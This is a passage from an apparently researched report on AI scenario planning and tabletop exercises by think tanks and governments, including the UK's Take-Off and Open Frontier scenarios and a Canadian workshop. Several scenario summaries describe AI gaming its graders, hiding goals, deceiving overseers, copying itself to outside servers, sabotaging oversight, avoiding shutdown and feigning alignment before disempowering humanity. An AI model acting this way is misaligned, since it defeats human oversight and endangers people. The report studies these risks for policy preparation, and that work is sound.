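Unlike a single story, a set of scenarios can show what would have happened if AI had developed differently. In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or progress stays gradual, and in whether one dominant actor or several competitors control the most advanced systems. CFG built the set by consulting experts and using *morphological analysis*, in which researchers list the possible states of each important factor and look for combinations that make sense.

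In the "Plateau" scenario, developers run out of good training data, and AI agents learn to fool the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. Investors lose interest. Talk of an arms race between the United States and China fades because officials no longer think AI will give anyone a decisive military advantage. In terms of the race models, coming second is now much less damaging, so competitors have less reason to take risks.

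"Plateau" then splits over a technical outcome, the result of a leading company's one last enormous training run, rather than over a decision as *AI 2027* does. In the ending called "A bright winter", the result is disappointing. AI stocks crash, but people keep using the cheap, useful tools they already have. Society has time to adapt, and nothing close to a catastrophe happens.

In the other ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the training run succeeds. A competitor openly releases a similarly capable model, and within months a group removes the model's protections. Criminals use it to attack businesses and local governments. After hackers compromise thousands of American servers, the authorities shut down the infected machines, which contains the breach but causes billions of dollars in collateral damage. Safeguards fail badly in this scenario, but the damage falls far short of Bostrom's threshold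 for civilizational devastation. The scenario also shows how earlier success can lead to later harm, since governments had come to rely on open models and saw little reason to restrict them.

"Plateau" wrongly described AI progress as levelling off by late 2026, when METR found it was speeding up. Progress could still stall later, so a policy that works only if AI keeps improving rapidly remains risky.

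RAND's eight scenarios for AGI, also from 2025, focus more on which countries and groups would gain power. One of the main differences between them is how centralized AGI development is. A shift in power can be very bad for the country that loses power without being a catastrophe for humanity, and it is easy to miss this distinction when people describe a race as something one side must win.

### Stories and games as evidence

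Readers can easily mistake a detailed scenario for a likely one. Suppose a story needs ten things to happen in turn, and each has an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, although no single step seems far-fetched. The ending could still be likely, because other sequences could lead to it. But a reader who finds *AI 2027* convincing has learned about one sequence and may forget to ask how many sequences end safely.

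The way people join these exercises creates another problem. Groups signed up for Intelligence Rising largely through word of mouth, and at least 39 of the 43 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many people in that movement already worry about AI risk. Such players might be unusually careful, which would make their refusal to delay deployment more worrying. But they may also take more risks in a game than they would in reality, because a bad roll harms no one and, after hours of play, they may want to see how the game ends. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

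The Intelligence Rising study also had no control group. To test whether rivalry makes players careless, researchers could randomly assign some groups to a version in which losing the race did not threaten their country, then compare how much each group spent on safety. The facilitators added ready-made policy options to the game in 2023, which might have allowed a rough comparison, but they left the games with those options out of the study. Even a well-run experiment would show only how people behave in the game.

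A scenario can also influence the race it describes. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the American vice-president, JD Vance. Its authors hope the events it describes won't happen. But an official could finish it convinced that the United States needs a longer lead, and in the story that thinking results in disaster.

Defenders of these methods reply that the purpose is to discover options and coordination failures, not to estimate probabilities. Governments have begun running their own exercises for the same purpose. This is a good defence of Intelligence Rising, which its designers mainly intended for teaching, and of CFG's scenarios, which are meant for testing policies. It works less well for *AI 2027*, which states that its goal is "predictive accuracy", so readers can reasonably judge it as a forecast.

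The case for using these games is strongest when they expose a flaw in a plan. A plan to win the race and then share the benefits has to explain why a rival would wait for its share. In the games, rivals often didn't wait, because they saw the leader's success as a threat to their survival. One such game is enough to show this gap in the plan, though even 43 games can't show how often a real government would attack.

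The facilitators came to believe that rival states should agree in advance to guarantee each other's independence, whoever builds transformative AI first. That would make losing less frightening, and lower enmity makes the race safer in both Armstrong and colleagues' model and Stafford and colleagues' model. But the facilitators don't know how a country that had fallen behind could be sure the winner would keep its word.

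## The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030

Researchers outside government produced *AI 2027* and Intelligence Rising, but the British government has also published a scenario in which a race outruns safeguards. "Take-Off" is one of five scenarios for AI in 2030 that the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), led by the government's chief scientific adviser, released in June 2026.

### From 32 combinations to five stories

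The method dates from 2023, when officials were preparing for that November's AI Safety Summit. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the office listed 27 uncertainties about AI with help from more than 70 experts, such as whether computing power would run short. It grouped them into five *critical uncertainties*, factors that are important and hard to predict: capability, access, safety, use and the geopolitical context.

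The office then chose two extreme outcomes for each of the five uncertainties. Access, for example, could be open, with many start-ups and freely available models, or controlled by a few large companies. The outcomes combine into 2⁵, or 32, possible futures, which is too many to write up, and some make little sense.

To find the ones that don't, the office used morphological analysis, as CFG did for its scenarios. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed the method for problems that people can't reduce to numbers. Suppose there are only two uncertainties, how many employers use AI and how many workers lose their jobs to it:

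| | Few job losses | Many job losses |
|---|---|---|
| **Little use of AI** | Coherent | Incoherent, because employers can't replace workers with software they don't use |
| **Heavy use of AI** | Coherent if AI mostly helps workers | Coherent if AI mostly replaces them |

Three of the four combinations remain. If there were three more uncertainties with two outcomes each, "little use, many job losses" would appear in eight of the 32 possible futures, and ruling out that combination would remove all eight.

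Checking pairs of answers instead of whole combinations saves more work as the problem grows. Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2002) describes a Swedish study of what to do with the country's bomb shelters after the Cold War. A simplified version has six policy questions with three or four possible answers each, which makes 2,304 combinations but only 201 pairs to check. One pair that fails the check is giving everyone the same quality of shelter while giving some regions priority.

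A future can pass every pairwise check and still make no sense as a whole, just as any two of three people can share a two-seat car but all three can't. A combination is also sometimes labelled "incoherent" only because the experts found it hard to believe.

After this step, GO-Science had 13 futures left, and experts voted for the five that were most diverse and interesting rather than the five most likely. Their selection therefore doesn't imply that each future has a 20 per cent chance.

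### The 2026 scores

By 2026 AI had changed so much that the Government Office for Science rewrote all the scenarios. It separated job losses from the use of AI, which made six uncertainties, and gave each a score from 1 to 5:

| | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Open Frontier** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
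| **Augmented Growth** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Transformation Economy** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Take-Off** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

"Distribution" means how many companies and countries compete at the frontier and how easily everyone else can get advanced AI. "Security" covers both misuse and loss of control, and a high score is good.

The scores run from the lowest to the highest outcome the office thinks plausible for 2030. So even a 1 for capability means AI much better than that of mid-2026, and even with a 5 for cooperation, the great powers compete and build AI weapons. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each allow 15,625 combinations, so the five scenarios cover very few of the possibilities.

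### Take-Off

In the Take-Off scenario, AI systems automate AI research, and each system helps build a better one. From 2029, the leading systems outperform human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Science makes decades of progress in a few years, and the economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom.

In one scenario, the United States leads in AI, with China close behind. The leading American companies have combined in a partnership with the government, and China has nationalised its AI industry. The US government gets each new system first. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. Even a small lead could let one country use cyberattacks to leave another blind and defenceless, so governments take more risks to avoid falling behind permanently.

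Meanwhile, the leading AI system has picked up goals of its own during training. It aims to resist human control and gain influence, and its developers don't know. Warnings emerge, including a leaked memo suggesting that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server. But each incident looks isolated, each fix seems to work, and people can no longer check the system's reasoning. Those in charge dismiss the concerns, partly because of the race and partly because the system deceives them. They give it significant control over critical systems, and it secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy.

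People are losing control in ordinary workplaces too. Unemployment is above recession levels, and only half the workers replaced by AI find new jobs. Managers still sign off on important decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand.

The main story ends in 2030, before any catastrophe. In a short outlook to 2040, the office suggests that the system could try to keep or extend its power by using cyberattacks or dangerous science, or by manipulating powerful people. In the most extreme case, this could threaten humanity's existence.

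Much of this resembles *AI 2027*, which also has hidden goals, sabotage, a leak and a Chinese rival not far behind. People who write AI scenarios tend to read one another's work, so the resemblance isn't independent confirmation. In *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on a single decision by an Oversight Committee. Take-Off has no such committee or decision, and control passes to the system through many smaller choices, each of which probably looked reasonable at the time.

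The setting is also close to the worst case in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The lead is small, losing would be terrible, and the people involved underestimate the danger, all of which push a leader to cut safety. In "Transformation Economy", governments cooperate just as little, but two American companies are far ahead of everyone else and security scores 4. That fits the model's result that a leader with a larger lead can be more cautious, but it isn't evidence for it, because the office chose the scores and the AI in that scenario is also less capable.

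It is less clear that ending the race would have saved anyone. If China had been far behind, the American partnership would have had time to investigate the leaked memo, but the system might have fooled the investigators as well. An agreement to slow down would therefore need to come with better ways of detecting deception.

The scenario's timeline may be too slow. METR's finding about Anthropic's faster progress suggests that the first step, AI speeding up AI research, began well before 2029. That doesn't make the later steps more likely, because they depend on the systems' goals and on how people respond to warnings.

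### Open Frontier

AI can also do serious damage without becoming nearly as powerful. In "Open Frontier", progress slows after 2028 because international conflict disrupts the supply of chips. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, nearly catch up with the best closed ones. Businesses switch to them because they are cheaper, and the leading AI companies lose much of their value. Chinese systems become the standard almost everywhere outside the United States and Europe.

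Anyone with an open-weight model can train it further to remove its safeguards. Governments and criminals use such models to run cyberattacks that last for weeks, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. Operators sometimes lose control of their systems altogether. These rogue systems have run vast numbers of copies of themselves, gathered resources, avoided shutdown and caused service outages.

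"Slow Burn" has the same capability score, but defenders generally keep up because AI helps them find and fix flaws and write software with fewer bugs. Security scores 4 in Slow Burn and 2 in Open Frontier. So in the office's view, the danger depends on who has access to AI as well as how capable it is. Other differences may also affect the security scores, since people in Open Frontier give AI more autonomy and their governments are more hostile to each other. The office also notes that openness has a safety advantage, because more people can examine the models.

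The software figures from 2026 also suggest that defenders' ability to keep up may depend less on their tools than on whether anyone has time to fix the flaws they find.

In both of these scenarios, slower progress also leads investors to pull back, and safety research suffers because it is harder to fund. In "AI Disappoints", the 2023 GO-Science scenario closest to Slow Burn, slow progress instead gave safety researchers time to make several breakthroughs. Both outcomes are possible, but delay alone may not let safeguards catch up, because the same companies often pay for both AI development and safety research. A government that wanted safety work to continue through a downturn might have to fund it.

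### Augmented Growth

"Augmented Growth" is the most hopeful of the five scenarios. AI can do most of what a remote worker can do, but people still supervise it, and unemployment stays stable. Security and cooperation both score 5.

The world reaches this point after dangerous AI incidents lead developers to make real progress on safety and governments to cooperate. Allies including the European Union and the Five Eyes countries agree on shared standards for the most capable systems. Countries also agree to keep humans involved in most military uses of AI.

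Other countries comply only partly with the international rules. Compliance is hard to confirm, and suspicion grows that some are cheating. The Soviet bioweapons programme shows how badly an agreement without inspectors can fail. The office doesn't explain how Augmented Growth would avoid the same problem, and in its outlook to 2040, dangerous systems could still spread.

Both Augmented Growth and Take-Off include warning incidents. In Augmented Growth, people recognise them as dangerous and can find safety measures that work. In Take-Off, the incidents seem unrelated and the fixes only appear to work. An incident is useful as a warning only if it is bad enough to get people's attention, mild enough to survive and clear enough to show what went wrong. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face seems to have met these conditions on a small scale, since OpenAI paused its frontier training afterwards,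 but it would be risky to assume that the next warning will be as clear.

### How the scenarios fit Bostrom's types

Neither Bostrom nor the Government Office for Science connects these scenarios with his types of vulnerability, so the matches below are an interpretation.

- **Take-Off** is mostly Type-2a, in which powerful actors have incentives to take a devastating risk. Either government might have investigated the warnings properly if it had been sure that its rival would slow down too. If the system would have deceived even two governments that were cooperating fully, the disaster would be closer to Type-0, an accident that nobody foresaw.
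- **Open Frontier** is closest to Type-1, in which so many people can cause mass destruction that someone will. It falls well short of that, because no attack in the story kills anything like 15 per cent of humanity. It also has a danger that Bostrom's account of human motives leaves out, since some of the attackers are AI systems.
- **Augmented Growth** isn't a vulnerability at all. It is a partial move out of the semi-anarchic default condition, through better global governance and without a surveillance state.
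- **Transformation Economy** has the structure of Type-2b, in which many small harms add up. Each firm saves money by replacing its staff, but consumers then have less to spend, which cancels out nearly all the growth that AI should have brought. The result is unemployment at the level of a recession, which is nowhere near Bostrom's threshold.

Slow Burn doesn't match any of the types. Take-Off is the only one of the five scenarios that could plausibly lead to an existential catastrophe soon after 2030, though the office warns that sudden breakthroughs could follow Transformation Economy too.

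### What changed after 2023

An annex to the 2026 scenarios matches each scenario with its closest predecessor. Two of the pairs are directly relevant to races and safeguards. The table leaves out job displacement, which had no separate score in 2023.

| | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI "Wild West" (2023)** | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Open Frontier (2026)** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
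| **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge (2023)** | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| **Take-Off (2026)** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

In AI "Wild West", criminals and hostile states use AI for fraud, voice cloning and espionage, and the police can't cope with the number of cases. The mainstream companies' safety systems work fairly well, so the main problem is misuse. In Open Frontier, attackers also target critical infrastructure, and some AI systems escape their operators' control.

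The capability score fell from 3 to 1, even though AI in the new story can do much more than AI in the old one, including writing nearly all code. The Government Office for Science lowered the score to show that progress had slowed, but real AI had improved so much in between that even the lowest score now describes more capable AI. Scores from the two years can't be compared directly, and someone who looked only at the numbers would think that the office had become less worried about open models.

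In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence. The system passes every agreed safety check, but evaluators can't tell whether it is safe or has recognised that they are testing it. Some researchers fear that it could start improving itself out of control. The scenario ends without settling whether the system is safe. According to GO-Science, some of the experts it consulted thought a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was implausible, while others thought the scenario plausible enough to plan for.

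In Take-Off, readers know that the system is misaligned, but the people in the story don't. The safety score drops from 4 to 1. The earlier 4 seems to have measured how safe the system looked, and it was generous for a system whose safety nobody could confirm.

The source of the danger also changed. In the 2023 set, only "Unpredictable Advanced AI" combined the highest capability with the lowest safety. Its powerful systems came from open-source developers, and much of the harm came from people misusing them. The office merged that scenario with "Knife's Edge" to make "Take-Off", where the most dangerous system belongs to a partnership between the American government and its leading companies. Restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would have prevented much of the harm in the old scenario, but not the harm in the new one.

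### "Potentially even existential harms"

One of the Government Office for Science's main findings in 2026 is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". Its October 2023 paper, *Future risks of frontier AI*, was more guarded. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat and added that many experts considered one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

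The 2023 paper lists three ways this might happen. A misaligned system could pursue its goals in ways that harm people. Intense competition could leave one company's system running many essential services, which then fail together. Or people could come to depend on AI that they don't understand and can no longer do without. These were separate possibilities in 2023, but by 2026 the office had combined elements of all three in one scenario, Take-Off, in which the race makes each one worse.

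The change in wording is notable for a government document, but neither version gives a probability. "Could" is compatible with Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and with one in a million. The document also says at the start that it is not a statement of policy, so it doesn't commit ministers to anything.

The words "without government intervention" partly reflect the office's decision to leave out any new action by the UK government, so that departments could test their own ideas against each future. Foreign governments do act in the scenarios. The scenarios can therefore show what might go wrong if Britain took no new action, but not whether anything it did would help.

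In 2023 GO-Science deliberately left largely benign futures out of its scenarios, because most of the experts thought that good outcomes would require new policies. When 32 members of the public discussed the scenarios in workshops, GO-Science found that they put safety above capability and preferred AI Disappoints, the scenario in which the technology did least. However, they had been shown mostly bad futures, and 32 people are too few to represent the country.

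### How departments use them

The office suggests three exercises. In *backcasting*, officials choose a future they want and work out which steps would lead there. In *stress testing*, they check an existing policy against all five scenarios. In the third, they imagine a shock, such as discovering that nobody can properly evaluate a very general AI system, and ask what they would do.

Suppose a department wanted every AI model to pass a safety test before going on sale in Britain. In Slow Burn, this might work well. In Open Frontier, a user could download a model that had passed the test and remove its safeguards. In Take-Off, the test would come months after the American government had started using the system, and the system might deceive the testers. The policy fails in these two scenarios for different reasons, so improving the test wouldn't be enough. The department would also need controls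 on what people do with open models, and earlier access to American models.

That last requirement would be hard to meet. In Take-Off, Britain and other middle powers have lost much of their influence, and the race is between two other countries. Britain could still help before that point, for example by working on verification methods that both sides might later accept.

According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wants the whole government to use the scenarios as a shared baseline. If the health and defence ministries each assumed a different future without knowing it, their plans might be incompatible.

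The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used the 2023 set and that it is in regular demand. The most detailed example the Office gives is from the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), which adapted the new scenarios for hospitals and care services. Officials assumed advanced AI would be available and asked how the health system would deploy and govern it. They chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each further into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the results were credible.

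This shows that a department found the scenarios useful enough to spend time on. The published account describes DHSC's process but mentions no resulting policy change. DHSC also dropped the two scenarios in which AI progress slows. One of these, Open Frontier, matters for health because hostile actors in it frequently use AI to disrupt critical infrastructure, and hospitals are an obvious target. Such attacks wouldn't require the advanced AI that DHSC assumed.

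## Scenario exercises with officials in Canada, Europe and the United States

An official can test a policy against the UK's scenarios alone. Elsewhere, officials have met to discuss AI crises or act them out, often in sessions run by a think tank. Organizers can learn things from these meetings that they couldn't learn from a written scenario, such as which questions a cabinet gets stuck on when time is short.

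### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people spent a day in Ottawa discussing what future AI could mean for national security. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet.

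The participants discussed scenarios from a background paper they had received beforehand. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain that the scenarios combine three uncertainties about 2030:

- **Capability.** AI progress has stalled, reached a plateau, continued fast, accelerated to AGI, or gone on to artificial superintelligence (ASI).
- **Controllability.** People can reliably control the most advanced systems, or they can't.
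- **Actors.** Many developers are at the frontier, or only a few (such as one each in the United States and China), or just one.

This gives 30 combinations (5 × 2 × 3). Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose five that they thought would bring out new or neglected security problems, so they favoured fast progress. They treated a plateau and fast progress as much the same, because people living through a plateau couldn't know whether a breakthrough was about to end it. For weaker AI they kept only the controllable versions, since reliable systems would spread further and create more chances for misuse. They consider controllable ASI highly unlikely by 2030, but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

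| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Stall** | Slightly better than in 2026 | Misuse |
| **Precarious Precipice** | Below AGI, but could jump at any time | Adopting AI too slowly or too fast |
| **Hypercompetition** | Two or more controllable ASIs | War |
| **Hyperpower** | One controllable ASI | Tyranny |
| **Rogue ASI** | One or more uncontrollable ASIs | Human extinction |

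None of the five scenarios is devoted to AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect AGI to lead to ASI almost at once, because a developer could run many fast copies of a human-level system. That is a large assumption, since shortages of chips or energy could slow the step from AGI to ASI. If that step took even two years, governments would be in great danger but still able to act, and the scenarios would not have prepared them for that period.

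Cass-Beggs and da Mota include the AI Stall scenario as a lower limit and call its assumption highly unrealistic. Even in this scenario, attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, because defenders are slow to adopt it. Workshop participants added that many organizations might come to depend on the same few AI systems, much as Japan's car makers once depended on a single pigment factory.

### Precarious Precipice

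In this scenario, AI agents can do coding and engineering work that takes a human expert hours or days. Agents could already do much of this work by late 2026. Progress towards AGI has met obstacles, but experts disagree about whether it is slowing or about to speed up. The name resembles Ord's, but his precipice is a period that may last centuries, while this one is the point just before a single technical breakthrough.

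Much of the competition here is over using AI rather than inventing it. A country that adopts too little AI falls behind economically and militarily, while one that adopts too much relies on systems that may interact in unexpected ways, and its people gradually lose their say in decisions. A country that would rather keep human officers in charge of its air defences may still automate them if its rival has an automated system that reacts in seconds, even if both countries would be safer with officers in charge. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that no country may be able to keep to the best level of adoption unless all the others accept similar limits.

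AI might also suddenly let one state find and destroy another's mobile nuclear weapons. That is close to Bostrom's "safe first strike", and it could happen without AGI.

In a variant, governments create the plateau with a coordinated ban on AGI and ASI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think this world could be highly prosperous and much less precarious, though hard to maintain. Its safety depends on the ban holding, because a ban, unlike a technical obstacle, doesn't stop developers who cheat without getting caught.

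Participants described AGI as "always one innovation away", but they talked at length about slower damage too. Some worried about young people who learn about the world mostly from AI-generated material, and about skills that would disappear once nobody did the work by hand. They feared that unemployment and distrust would give more people a motive for violence just as AI gave them better means. Their proposals included licences for AI developers and an incident-reporting system like aviation's.

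### Hypercompetition

In Hypercompetition, Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that people can control ASI, which lets them examine what rivalry would do even without misalignment. Several developers reach ASI at about the same time because each has enough chips, energy and talent, because hackers steal the leading designs, and because nobody is confident enough of winning to attack the others first.

In one version, five private companies each have an ASI: two in the United States, two in China and one elsewhere. A small group, such as the chief executive and close colleagues, controls each system. Governments either leave the companies alone or have fallen under their control. The companies take growing risks to dominate one another, and their cyberattacks could lead to wars that their client governments fight for them. Some participants expected governments to nationalize such companies after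 recognizing how important ASI was. In the scenario, governments have either failed to do so or chosen not to.

In the other version, the United States and China have each merged their leading developers into a state project. Neither can be sure of defeating the other without suffering badly. The result could be a stable stand-off, especially if each ASI correctly advises its government that peace is in its interest. The most dangerous time would be earlier, while capabilities were still changing quickly and either side could misjudge who was ahead, as happened with the missile gap. Participants compared this to the Cold War and worried that a mistaken belief about superiority could lead to a pre-emptive attack.

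Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite deterrence by sabotage as an alternative if cooperation fails. They propose that rivals develop protocols to keep sabotage and retaliation limited and predictable. Agreed steps might reduce the danger of escalation, but a government under attack would have to believe that its rival would stop at the agreed step.

Uncontrollable ASIs would still be easier to build in this world, and they might overpower the controlled ones because nobody would restrict their actions. Both governments would therefore have to stop anyone else from building an uncontrollable ASI. Even after both had reached ASI, they would have to resist the temptation to gain an edge by loosening the controls on their own systems.

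### Hyperpower and Rogue ASI

In Hyperpower, one company or government reaches ASI first and uses it to hold everyone else back. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that even a well-established democracy's checks and balances would be enough, particularly if the same people controlled the ASI and the army. They suggest putting the ASI under an international body whose members include rival military powers, each able to retaliate if another tried to seize it. This partly addresses the fear of a world tyranny, but it relies on a continuing threat of war between the members.

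Participants discussed an American and a Chinese Hyperpower separately. In the American case, several thought nuclear war was the main risk, because an adversary might attack before the gap grew too wide. They also considered that the United States might pretend to destroy its ASI and keep using it in secret. In the Chinese case, some called the scenario "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody identified any benefits. Several said that the United States was Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that, some replied that Canada should hope to be on the United States' good side. These remarks are better evidence of how the participants saw the two countries than of what either would do with an ASI.

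Rogue ASI is the scenario in which competition erodes safety most directly. The most careful companies develop safe systems or keep them contained, but reckless rivals skimp on safety and overtake them. The resulting ASI pretends to share human goals until it no longer needs people, then destroys or disempowers humanity. Participants considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but recognized that this could cause mass starvation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think prevention is far safer, since a clever enough system could persuade people not to act until it was too late.

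In the closing session, one participant said the riskiest scenarios were those with ASI in the fewest hands. In most of the race models, however, more competitors mean more danger. Both can be right, because the models mainly deal with accidents, while concentrated control makes tyranny easier. A government that broke up a dominant developer to prevent tyranny might therefore make an accident more likely.

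### Does a 5 per cent chance oblige governments to prepare?

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even if AGI or ASI had only a 5 per cent chance of arriving within five years, a government without plans for it would be irresponsible, because so much would be at stake.

Suppose that AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. In a country of 40 million people, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.1 × 40 million, or 200,000 lives. If $100 million of preparation removed 1 per cent of that danger, it would save 2,000 lives in expectation at $50,000 each, which would be a bargain. But if the country could remove only a hundred-thousandth of the danger, because foreign governments and a few companies made all the important decisions, the same spending would save two lives at $50 million each.

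The argument is therefore sound for preparation that has a reasonable chance of working. It doesn't rely on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, and 5 per cent looks low after the progress of 2026. Some measures, such as better cyber defences and offline copies of vital records, would be useful even if AGI never came. A workshop participant compared them to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams.

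Cass-Beggs and da Mota distinguish "no regrets" policies, which help in most scenarios, from "necessary bets", which a government needs only in particular ones. They go beyond preparation and suggest that it may be necessary to implement both kinds as soon as possible. Some of the bets conflict, so a government can draft them all in advance but can't carry them all out at once. For AI Stall, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend removing regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption, while for Precarious Precipice they recommend international limits on overall adoption if necessary.

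### What the Canadian government has adopted

Cass-Beggs and da Mota drew on the workshop discussion to make recommendations, which include preventing AGI and ASI anywhere in the world until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. The recommendations are not Canadian government policy, and they note in the preface that the contents don't necessarily reflect the views of every participant or organization.

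Canada published a national AI strategy in June 2026, more than a year after the workshop. The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, notes that the strategy describes the economic benefits of AI at length but omits security and military matters. A contributor to the network's forum reports that more than 30 members of parliament and senators have called superintelligence a national security priority. The workshop had no visible effect on the strategy, though officials may have made plans that they haven't published.

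Policy Horizons Canada, the federal foresight office, looked at more familiar problems in *Foresight on AI* (February 2026), which uses comics and invented letters to show how AI could change daily life. In one comic, a father asks his AI assistant to find a pizza coupon, and the assistant gives away his biometric data to get it. In another, landlords' software keeps rejecting a reliable tenant, partly because her brother visits at night to look after her son.

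"Algorithms in the shadows" is the scenario most closely related to safeguards. In it, institutions have rushed to deploy unreliable AI because it is cheap and efficient, with safety as an afterthought. People suffer financial, emotional and physical harm and struggle to find out who is responsible. These harms fall on individuals and do not approach civilizational devastation. The rush also does not depend on competition with a foreign rival.

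### Cabinet ministers for a day

Participants in Ottawa discussed what a government might do, while officials in three European exercises had to make the decisions themselves. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes these exercises, which took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a crisis with two turns.

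In the first turn, criminals use a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. If ministers act against the company, they must admit that they failed to oversee it and accept the economic cost of damaging a national asset. They also can't measure the danger themselves, so they rely on risk assessments from the developer, which has its own interests to protect.

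A government that has put its money and reputation behind one developer may be reluctant to impose the fine that solves the two-developer game. The simple race models don't include this conflict of interest.

In the second turn, a rival releases an open-weight model with the same capabilities and few safety constraints. Ministers could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but they can't control copies of the new model that users have already downloaded. Restricting FlowGPT would also achieve less, because criminals could switch to the rival's model. Ministers would have to rely more on protecting the targets, and participants suggested simulating attacks on critical systems.

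By the end, the participants wanted governments to have:

- **Thresholds agreed in advance** for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Without them, players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.
- **A review of cyber defences**, so that ministers know which systems are most exposed and can decide what to protect first.
- **Their own technical experts**, who can evaluate a model without relying on its developer.
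- **Specific, practical advice** for the organizations most at risk, which participants found more useful than broad warnings.
- **International arrangements** that they can activate quickly, because negotiations were too slow during the crisis.
- **Regular information from developers**, which governments could demand in return for funding or contracts.

That last idea could make public funding part of the solution. A government that pays a developer has a reason to protect it, but it can also make the money conditional on access to information about the model. It would need to set this condition before paying.

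The same issues dominated all three sessions, which is better evidence than a single game would give. But the organizers had built some of those issues into the story. For example, players who have no independent way to evaluate a model will naturally conclude that they need one.

### Exercises in the United States

On 18 September 2025 about 80 people, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, organized the meeting. It was a forum with panels, so nobody had to make a decision under pressure. According to the Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), several speakers warned that an AI system pursuing goals in a competitive market might deceive people or avoid being shut down if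 that helped it succeed. The failure might then be a long, unnoticed pattern of behaviour rather than a single obvious malfunction.

Panellists also questioned whether the United States and China were in a symmetrical race. They thought China was focusing more on spreading useful AI through existing industries, under a strategy called "AI Plus", while American companies talked more about AGI. Several argued that competition between companies set the pace and that governments were mostly reacting. If so, an agreement between the two governments would remove only part of the pressure to race unless it also restrained racing between companies in the same country.

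The Federation of American Scientists drew up a list of policy options after the forum. One option, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, is a government-wide centre for AI risk that would combine intelligence with emergency planning. Another is regular war games that include loss of control. The Federation says that individual participants don't necessarily endorse these options.

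Think tanks have run such games. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a simulation in which players took the roles of US government departments and received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference followed, and then the possibility that China had discovered AGI. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* faces a similar problem, with an unclear warning and a rival that may benefit from any pause. RAND has also used its "Day After" method for AGI crises. After one exercise, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Infinite Potential* that the US government monitor the spread of dangerous AI capabilities and improve its early warning of biological threats.

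Exercises by federal agencies have dealt with more immediate problems. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first AI tabletop exercise with private companies. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident. CISA didn't disclose the details, but an official said the exercise explored "threats we are seeing now", according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). SecurityWeek reports that the agency planned to put the lessons into a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents and test it in a second exercise. CISA published the playbook in January 2025.

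Officials can also use an exercise to speed up adoption. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for a half-day session on cyber defence. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) gives the session's purpose as accelerating the adoption of AI agents. Faster adoption may well be right for cyber defence, where attackers already use AI, but it is also the kind of pressure that makes the Precarious Precipice scenario dangerous.

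### The OECD's trajectories

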